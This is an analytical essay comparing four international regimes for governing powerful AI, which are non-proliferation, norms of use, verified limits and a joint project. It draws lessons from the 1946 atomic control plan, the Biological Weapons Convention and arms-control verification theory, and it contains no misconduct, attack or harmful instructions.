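# Four regimes for governing powerful AI between states: non-proliferation, rules of use, verified limits and a joint democratic project

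## The problem and the four kinds of regime

A government considering whether to slow or limit the development of powerful AI has to decide without knowing whether rival governments will do the same. Powerful AI, which many researchers call transformative AI, means AI able to change the economy or the balance of military power quickly and irreversibly. If all the leading states hold back, they gain time to make the systems safe, but a state that holds back alone loses ground, and the dangerous systems may arrive anyway. States can respond with a regime, which is a set of rules among themselves and the means of applying them. Most proposals fall into four kinds: limiting the technology to a few holders, agreeing on how its holders may use it, capping its development and checking that everyone respects the cap, and building it together in one organisation.

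The decision became concrete in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw both positions as attempts to contain China. AI was nonetheless at the top of the agenda for the next meeting of presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow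 down AI* (2026). Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the difficulty they faced, which is that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

### What powerful AI is made from

Developers need algorithms, data and compute. Compute is computing power, measured in chips or in the number of operations performed. Algorithms and data are poor targets for control. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that people can easily copy, share and steal both, and that many groups can devise the algorithms themselves. In the United States, a rule against publishing code could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech.

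Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. A single firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Whoever controls a chokepoint like this can influence who builds large data centres without inspecting anyone's code. The 2024 paper puts the computing cost of many frontier applications at about $100 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that chips share useful features with nuclear material: both have civilian and military uses, require heavy investment, come in countable quantities and pass through a concentrated supply chain. Chhabra (2025), presenting Anthropic's view to the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains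 from the controls it recommends, but the academic literature largely supports its view on this point.

Models also cost far more to create than to use. A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and it costs millions of dollars. Running the finished model is called inference, and a single use may cost a few cents. Few organisations can therefore create a leading model, but a great many could run one if they obtained a copy of the weights. A rule that takes effect before or during training has to reach only a handful of actors.

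This advantage may not last. The compute needed for a given result falls every year, and a developer can also use fewer chips for longer. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that the most advanced AI may go on requiring large clusters of chips, which outsiders can monitor fairly easily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that in the long run widely available hardware will suffice even for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human across nearly all mental work. Both can be true if the most advanced AI keeps needing large clusters while the hardware needed for any fixed level of capability shrinks. In that case, controlling chips would delay the spread of a given capability, but nobody knows for how long.

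### Four regimes

Non-proliferation keeps a technology, or the inputs needed to make it, from spreading beyond a few holders. It forbids the holders to pass these things on and everyone else to acquire them, so most of the burden falls on the states without them. The leading states enforce it with export controls, threats and rewards such as security guarantees. They can act alone, as the United States has done with its chip controls. They can also form an informal group, like the 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which control transfers of weapons and their precursors, or sign a treaty, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Enforcement mainly requires monitoring goods that cross borders, which is less intrusive than monitoring what a state does inside its own. Much of the difficulty comes from the enforcing states themselves, because their firms want to sell to the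 excluded states and great powers tend to overlook violations by friendly ones.

Norms of use allow states that already have powerful AI to keep it but forbid particular uses, such as letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. These states enforce the norms on one another through protest, damage to reputation and the threat to drop the same restraint. They can do this only if they can see how the others behave, or at least how they plan to behave. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states could open their military doctrines to scrutiny without compromising the weapons themselves. But a doctrine is only a statement of intent, and a breach may come to light only in a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep AI out of launch decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them.

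Verified limits are caps on AI development that bind all states, including the strongest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines a ban on training above a set threshold with consolidation of chips, monitoring of chip production and use, and restrictions on research. In the weaker version of enforcement, states police the cap themselves and retaliate against violators, perhaps with a neutral monitor that can report but not intervene. In the stronger version, an international body can prevent any large training run it has not permitted. Both versions depend on verification, which is how one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors must learn what a rival's computers are doing and whether it has undeclared ones within the breakout time, the time a cheating state needs to gain a decisive advantage.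 A flat cap on computing is easier to check than a rule that separates good uses of a chip from bad ones.

A joint project is one organisation, owned by several states, that develops the most advanced AI on their behalf. Participating states give up building such systems separately, and in a worldwide version every state does so. The organisation enforces this by controlling an essential input, probably advanced chips, and by staying so far ahead that a competing effort looks pointless. Its members have to know where large stocks of chips are, but they have less need to know what each state computes, because no state would hold enough chips to build a rival system. The model is the 1946 American plan for atomic energy, which failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, even other great powers might have no hope of catching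 up, but they concede that those powers might find this unacceptable. Anyone who captured the organisation would also hold enormous power.

### The taxonomy of 2024

Emery-Xu and colleagues arrive at these options by asking when a regime intervenes and who enforces it. A regime can act on a technology's development, its proliferation to new holders, or its deployment. The enforcers can be substate bodies (such as professional associations and firms), states, or international organisations. That gives nine combinations, shown here with the paper's examples.

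| Stage | Enforced below the state | Enforced by states | Enforced internationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Professional guardrails on research (the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA) | Technology caps (Biological Weapons Convention) | Verification by an agency (International Atomic Energy Agency, Chemical Weapons Convention) |
| Proliferation | Publication norms | Non-proliferation (NPT, export controls) | International monopoly (the 1946 atomic plan, a "CERN for AI") |
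| Deployment | Soft law, such as professional standards | National standards (EU AI Act) | International regulation (World Trade Organization) |

People who see AI as very dangerous tend to favour the top row, because intervening early leaves further lines of defence if it fails. A state that cannot tell whether it will win the AI race has reason to accept a regime that protects the losers. As it grows more confident of winning, it will want less governance, or a regime with fewer members. Verified limits may therefore be easiest to agree on before any state has pulled far ahead.

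The paper finds only four outcomes potentially viable for states' military programmes. The first, "NPT+", combines non-proliferation with norms of use and compensates excluded states, for example by giving them remote access to powerful models but not the weights. The second is verified limits, and the third is an international monopoly. The fourth is dominance by a single actor, which could come about without any agreement, through economies of scale or a growing technological lead. According to the paper, this is not unlikely, and there is no reason to expect the winner to be as restrained as the United States was when it alone had nuclear weapons.

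Either half of NPT+ can exist without the other. American chip controls restrict who gets the hardware but not what American forces do with it. A pledge about nuclear launch restricts a use without limiting access to hardware. The two halves also require different evidence of compliance, which is a good reason to examine them separately.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) instead sorts 49 proposals into seven models by function, from building scientific consensus to distributing benefits, which helps somebody designing an organisation. Classifying regimes by stage and enforcer shows more directly what a state must give up and what its rivals must be able to observe. Real arrangements may well mix the types. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the possibility of a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy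 among them.

### Why professional norms and national law are not enough

Suppose two states can each race to build powerful AI or hold back. Both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, because a race leaves less time for safety and raises the risk of war. But each does better by racing no matter what the other does, since it either gains a lead or avoids falling behind. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from a coordination problem, such as choosing a common technical standard, where nobody gains by deviating once everyone has settled on one.

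Rivalry over AI may not always be a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would race even if it knew its rival had stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which a dangerous incident makes a complete stop the ideal outcome, but Washington and Beijing each worry that the other will keep racing. If each would stop provided the other did, reliable information about the other side could be enough to make both stop. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would also need penalties. The usual penalty between states is later retaliation, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that one successful violation of an AI agreement might give the violator so much power that nobody could retaliate.

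Professional norms work well where experts agree and the stakes are modest. In 1940 the physicist Leó Szilard persuaded his colleague Louis Turner not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. In 1975, after a temporary moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from different organisms, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety measures for it. But the sanctions behind these measures were professional, so they did not constrain people who sought other rewards or worked outside the profession's circles, and they did not prevent the later birth of gene-edited babies. An AI conference modeled on Asilomar produced principles but no concrete measures to contain risk. Such norms are weakest when a discovery promises great wealth or a shift in military power, as powerful AI does on both counts.

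National law, backed by courts and fines, works well for governing deployment. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, Americans are the ones harmed. But a country that restrains AI development puts itself at a disadvantage, and its companies will object on those grounds, as the French firm Mistral did when it lobbied against strict European rules for general-purpose models. States also tend to exempt their own defence establishments, which rivals fear most. A government can stop a race to the bottom within its own country by binding all competitors at once, but Rendall and colleagues observe that this is much harder across borders. Voluntary international pledges face the same pressure. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the G7 countries kept the risk reports under their Hiroshima Process voluntary so that none would hamper its own AI industry.

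### NPT+ and the levelling-off condition

Emery-Xu and colleagues judge NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral regimes, although their abstract says it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. They argue from precedent and from the interests of the leading powers, which have reason to support NPT+ because it preserves their position. It can also grow gradually out of export controls that some of them already apply. Cheating matters less too, because each new holder upsets the balance of power less than the one before, so a tenth nuclear state would alter it only slightly, whereas the first transformed it.

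Verified limits have less precedent. The paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The United States, for example, accepted limits on missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 but withdrew once the technology began to look workable. The argument depends heavily on the qualification about substitutes. Major powers have accepted intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is on the paper's list of arms control treaties since 1868, but they could do without chemical weapons.

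NPT+ is enough only if risks level off once a few states hold the technology. Nuclear risks did, at least as far as the number of weapons was concerned. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after any attack, one more warhead added little, and they were able to agree on reductions. Something similar could happen with AI if developers learned to make one class of systems reliably follow their makers' intentions, and systems outside that class were only slightly more capable. The states holding the technology would then have little reason to gamble on riskier systems. But if a stronger and riskier system always offers a worthwhile advantage, NPT+ would only delay a disaster, because fewer states would be gambling but each could keep doing so.

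Whether such a club is desirable also depends on two unknowns. The first is whether states outside it can benefit from AI without obtaining the technology or its dangerous inputs. If ordinary economies depend on the same chips as advanced AI, the excluded states will not tolerate the restriction for long. The second is whether AI will give small groups weapons that have no defence. If it does, keeping AI in few hands will be necessary, though it may not be enough.

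The evidence from 2026 does not favour the view that AI progress will level off. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors. If that continues, a small lead today can become a large one later, and the temptation to cut corners grows inside the club as well as outside it. Rendall and colleagues report reasons for doubt. New ideas still have to pass through procurement and production, and espionage could make any lead short-lived. Both would make winning the race less valuable. But a government has to choose its policy before it knows whether these effects will be strong enough to matter, and until they are, the holders of the technology have a motive to race one another that NPT+ does not remove.

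## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

States have less reason to race for a powerful technology if none of them holds it separately. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed such an arrangement. An international body would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material, and countries would have no atomic weapons of their own. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries built large arsenals. The plan is the main precedent for a joint AI project, and drafting it also showed why inspection between rivals is so difficult.

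In 1944, before the first atomic bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating international control. His memorandum to Roosevelt, as summarised in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), called for a complete exchange of information, a guarantee of common security and cooperation among scientists. It did not explain how to verify compliance or dispose of existing weapons, and neither leader took up the idea. Bohr later called his goal an "open world", in which no country would have to fear what another was preparing in secret.

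A detailed plan came only after the war. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US government needed a proposal for it. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to draft one, led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the writing. In March the consultants delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

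### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system for a treaty that would let every country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes but ban bombs. However, peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, and an inspector who finds one running does not know what its owner intends to do with the plutonium.

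The workload would also be enormous. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of preventing diversion. The inspectors would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that people of this quality would take a job that meant looking for evidence of bad faith.

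The consultants gave even more weight to the political problem. As long as rival states ran the dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a strong reason to start a secret programme. They concluded unanimously that a ban policed only by inspectors offered no prospect of security.

### Why ownership is easier to check than use

The plan would have taken the dangerous activities away from states altogether. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do other research, produce radioactive tracers for medicine and run small reactors, under licence and with light inspection.

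This makes checking easier because any uranium mine not run by the Authority is itself a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light". If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to track the ore to find out how it was used. The same reasoning applies to enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. The Authority could also choose designs and sites that made diversion easy to spot, and doing its own research could help it attract good scientists and keep up with new methods.

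The Authority could not find a hidden mine through ownership alone, so its geologists would need access to every country for their surveys. The consultants suggested that an international court could ask a country to let the Authority into a suspicious site if the Authority made a good enough case. Otherwise they relied on the size of a secret programme, which would need a whole chain of large and unusual facilities, from the mine to the bomb. They thought nobody could hide all of it. Their argument is therefore weaker for secret facilities than for ones inspectors can see, because it depends on how conspicuous the technology is.

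The consultants also planned for the system breaking down. The Authority could not defend its plants against the host country, so it would spread them around the world. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond. But the plants would also shorten the time a host country needed to make a bomb, as Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, pointed out when he presented the plan to the UN in June. According to *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, a country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

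Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The consultants thought that uranium and plutonium could be "denatured", or treated so that they would still work in reactors but would need a major effort to purify before they could be used in bombs. Much of the activity they were willing to leave to states depended on this. The public debate soon raised doubts about the method, and an April press release from the State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), describes a meeting of Manhattan Project scientists to reassess it. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing in this sense is not technically possible. The other assumption was that rich uranium deposits were rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much ore that controlling the mines was no longer practical, as Summerscales (2026) explains in the Los Alamos laboratory article *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

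### Who would have to go first

Baruch was a financier whom President Truman trusted to protect American interests. He kept the Authority but added penalties, which Barnard and colleagues had not set. He wanted immediate and certain punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also insisted that the five great powers should not be able to use their vetoes in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. He was less definite than Barnard and colleagues about who would own the mines, and Zaidi and Dafoe read his version as shifting mining and refining towards private industry.

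The veto probably mattered less than its dominance of the public argument suggested. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, and the other powers could make that threat with or without a Security Council vote.

The order of steps mattered more. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Moscow would therefore have given up military secrets at the start, while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process with little to lose. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Much of it was already in the March report, although they present it as Baruch's doing. In that report, the consultants also put raw materials first and assured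 American readers that the country would remain in a favourable position if the plan collapsed along the way. They considered the timetable negotiable and thought it would not affect whether the system worked, but it did affect whether anyone would join.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a draft treaty that reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament first. Countries would stop making atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from June 1946, adds that each country would have six months to pass its own laws punishing violations. Two UN committees would handle compliance and the exchange of information under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

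Washington thought the Soviet proposal would leave it defenceless, because it would have to destroy its bombs before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the United States would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because it was sending its wartime army home while Soviet troops remained in Europe. In *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report from July, the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens pointed out that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteriological warfare, yet all the major powers had continued their research and held large stocks during the war. Gromyko answered such criticism by saying that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

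Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's timetable. The American timetable required the Soviet Union to open up to inspection before the United States disarmed, and the Soviet timetable reversed that order. Smaller steps in parallel might have reduced the risk to both. An American proposal from December 1945 had allowed work on one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, but Baruch's version made each concession depend on the stage before it.

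The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because Moscow could block the proposals in the Security Council. Debate continued into 1948, but by early 1947 the plan had no chance of being adopted.

### The race that followed

The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. By then the number of bombs had passed 100. The United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and tested one in November 1952. Zaidi and Dafoe date the Soviet equivalent to November 1955. Britain became a nuclear power in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. There were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, and according to Summerscales, the arms race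 had produced well over 50,000 by the mid-1980s.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a weaker institution founded in 1957, took the place of the Authority. It inspects nuclear facilities that states own. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about lessons for AI, Signore Galilei infers that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. IAEA inspectors now do much of what the report considered hopeless, which shows that the consultants were too pessimistic about inspection in general. But the IAEA did not do the job intended for the Authority. It arrived after the leading powers had armed themselves, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that its monitoring applies largely to regional powers. The great powers have not opened their own nuclear programmes to such invasive monitoring.

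### Why the talks failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is Soviet resistance to foreign inspectors, which lasted for decades under Stalin and his successors. Progress came only when satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling made it possible to watch from a distance. But the Soviet position in 1946 was less rigid than Gromyko's speeches suggest. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes how a scientific adviser warned in October that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. This conceded little, since the bodies would have sat within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

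Others blame the plan's failure on the American lead in atomic weapons. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, and its timetable gave him grounds for saying so. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost any hope it had for international control and continued the talks for propaganda. They say much the same of the Soviet side, which also hoped to learn about the American programme. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the effort failed, but he also criticised his own government for relying on UN forums instead of dealing directly with the Soviet leaders.

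The third explanation, that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever anyone offered him, has the best evidence. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and it continued throughout the talks. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. This is a participant's late recollection, but it fits the dates. Gromyko also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Soviet determination was partly a response to the American lead. This evidence does not show whether an earlier approach, such as the one Bohr wanted in 1944, would have changed Stalin's mind.

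Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. If that is right, the episode is weak evidence about the merits of international ownership, because nobody ever tried it. It is better evidence about timing, because the Soviet Union had already committed itself to catching up when the United States made its offer.

### Uranium and chips

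Advanced chips, like uranium, are a physical input that comes from few sources, so a modern Authority could try to control them as the one proposed in 1946 would have controlled ore.

The "red light" would work less well for chips, however. In 1946 uranium and thorium had few commercial uses, so hardly anyone had a legitimate reason to mine them. Companies worldwide buy advanced chips for ordinary business, so a treaty could not treat every purchase as a violation. It could let only the Authority hold more than a certain number of chips, much as the consultants left small reactors under national control because these could not produce enough material for a bomb. Inspectors would then have to count them and check that nobody was combining several permitted holdings into one forbidden system. This would be harder than noticing a mine but easier than finding out what each chip is computing.

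Model weights have no close equivalent in the atomic case. A country that stole the design of a bomb still needed uranium and a large industry to build one, so the consultants could look forward to a time when there would be no atomic secrets. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. An AI authority therefore could not be as open as Bohr wanted without giving its models away. Spreading its facilities among member countries to keep a balance would also put copies of the weights within reach of each host government.

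International ownership would be more disruptive for AI than for atomic energy in 1946. The American government controlled the plants it was offering to hand over, and the atomic power industry did not yet exist. The consultants expected about half of future atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants. Private companies build most AI and already sell it throughout the economy, so governments would have to take over or restrict a business on which many others depend. The danger of AI is also harder to demonstrate, since everyone in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima. A training run is harder to detect than a bomb test because it produces no explosion.

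A plan that relied on chips being scarce might also work only for a short time. Barnard and colleagues wanted a system that would remain valid for a decade or two, but uranium stopped being scarce sooner than that. A given AI capability needs less computing power each year, so an authority that controlled the largest stocks of chips would have to keep lowering the amount it allowed others to hold. Each reduction would affect more ordinary users.

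## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

The consultants behind the 1946 atomic plan thought that inspectors could not police a ban on bombs, so they proposed international ownership. For biological weapons, the great powers instead agreed in 1972 on a complete ban without inspections. The Soviet Union was already expanding its secret programme and kept violating the treaty until the country dissolved. Later attempts to add inspections failed, partly because inspections can threaten the state that accepts them.

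### What the convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons designed to spread them, and it gave members nine months to destroy any they already had. Whether a stock is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can grow the same bacterium in the same kind of tank, so an inspector would have to judge whether the amount was reasonable for making the vaccine.

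Britain proposed the ban in July 1969. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, and the talks stalled. President Nixon gave up the American biological programme that November without waiting for a treaty. Moscow accepted a separate biological treaty in March 1971, but without verification. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony to the US Congress, that the text the two superpowers negotiated dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty, partly because it thought the controls inadequate.

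According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the signatories did not believe verification was possible but signed anyway because a violation would not have critically threatened them. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and the great powers had a better deterrent in nuclear weapons. British analysts thought germ warfare would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. A ban also kept a cheap weapon of mass destruction away from poorer states.

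The American position on chemical weapons supports this explanation. According to a U.S. Department of State history of the negotiations, Washington wanted to deal with biological and chemical weapons separately because many countries kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks. Those countries would be reluctant to give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same, so they insisted on verification.

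### The Soviet programme

The Soviet programme began in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the standard history, reports that the programme lasted 65 years and employed 65,000 people. Leitenberg, who co-wrote that history, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making weapons if war seemed near, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of the order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

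The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons even though it had a vast nuclear arsenal, which complicates the argument about substitutes. Nuclear weapons meant the West could tolerate being deceived, but they did not remove the Soviet motive to cheat.

An early sign of the programme came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people around a military facility in Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The heated dispute with Washington that followed lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

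The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close it on as many as fifteen occasions. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and that September Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities to visits. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on access, which ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. By then Russia's official position was that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the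 Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Without inspections, an honest state also has difficulty proving its honesty. After Nixon's announcement, and until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence falsely that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false story did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Still, Moscow had no inspectors who could have shown that the story was false.

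Detection is also of little use if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to avoid confronting violators to protect negotiations. There is some support for this in the signing of a major nuclear treaty by the United States and Gorbachev in July 1991, while he was still denying the biological weapons programme. But that treaty had its own inspections and did not depend on his honesty about the programme.

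### Why the inspection protocol failed

After the Cold War, the convention's members tried to add the verification system that the 1972 text lacked. Government experts studied possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and from 1995 a negotiating group worked on a legally binding protocol. The protocol would have created an international organisation whose inspectors would regularly visit declared biological facilities and could investigate suspicious ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, members still disagreed in early 2001 about export controls and how much inspectors would be allowed to see.

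In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed, and the Obama administration did not revive them. Its strategy also left out a verification protocol, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009).

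The two American objections are hard to meet together, because wider access could help inspectors catch more cheats but would also expose more secrets. A small weapons effort can look like ordinary research, so inspectors would need to see a great deal, much of it belonging to drug companies or biodefence laboratories.

### When no level of inspection is acceptable

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security has prevented many arms control agreements. They reason that an arms race is expensive for both sides, and that a state can show it is complying with a limit by letting its rival inspect it. Fear of secret cheating therefore cannot fully explain why agreements are rare, so something must also stop states from allowing enough inspection to remove that fear.

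In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. If the second state catches the first cheating, the agreement ends. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and c is the cost of the attempt. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if the other state catches and punishes it. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

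As an invented example, suppose p is 0.1, c is 1, S is 10 and G is 50. The chance of detection must then be at least one third. If the weapon's value, G, doubles to 100 and nothing else changes, the chance must be at least about 89 percent. An agreement on a decisive weapon therefore needs much better monitoring than one on a marginal weapon.

States can sometimes do this with satellites and spies. Otherwise the state under suspicion has to let inspectors in, and they will see more than the forbidden weapons. They may learn where its defences are weak or how to target its bases. The state will refuse if this knowledge would make its rival prefer attacking or building up forces to keeping the agreement. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. When no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.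 The model implies that two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon, if inspection revealed only whether they were complying.

Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003 is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The organisation that had concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Both governments would have been better off with an agreement, but inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have endangered Saddam. The episode also shows that neutral inspectors can help only if the inspected state trusts them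 to keep its secrets from its enemies.

The trade-off is worst for technologies with many civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) focus on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Biology and AI are difficult on both counts. A data centre may serve businesses and intelligence agencies on identical chips, and an inspector looking for a forbidden training run could discover the secrets of either.

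### Have major powers ever accepted verified limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that major powers have never clearly accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon for which they had no substitute. The five treaties below are the most important tests of that claim.

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size, guns and total tonnage of the battleships of five navies | Espionage and press reports, with no inspections |
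| INF Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, on-site inspections and permanent monitoring at one missile plant in each country |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | Satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Declarations, and inspections by an international agency |
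| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 on-site inspections a year |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of the five that bans development outright and has international inspectors. They oversaw the destruction of members' declared stocks, including the American and Russian ones. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury. The major powers had nuclear and conventional alternatives to chemical weapons, so the convention does not contradict the claim.

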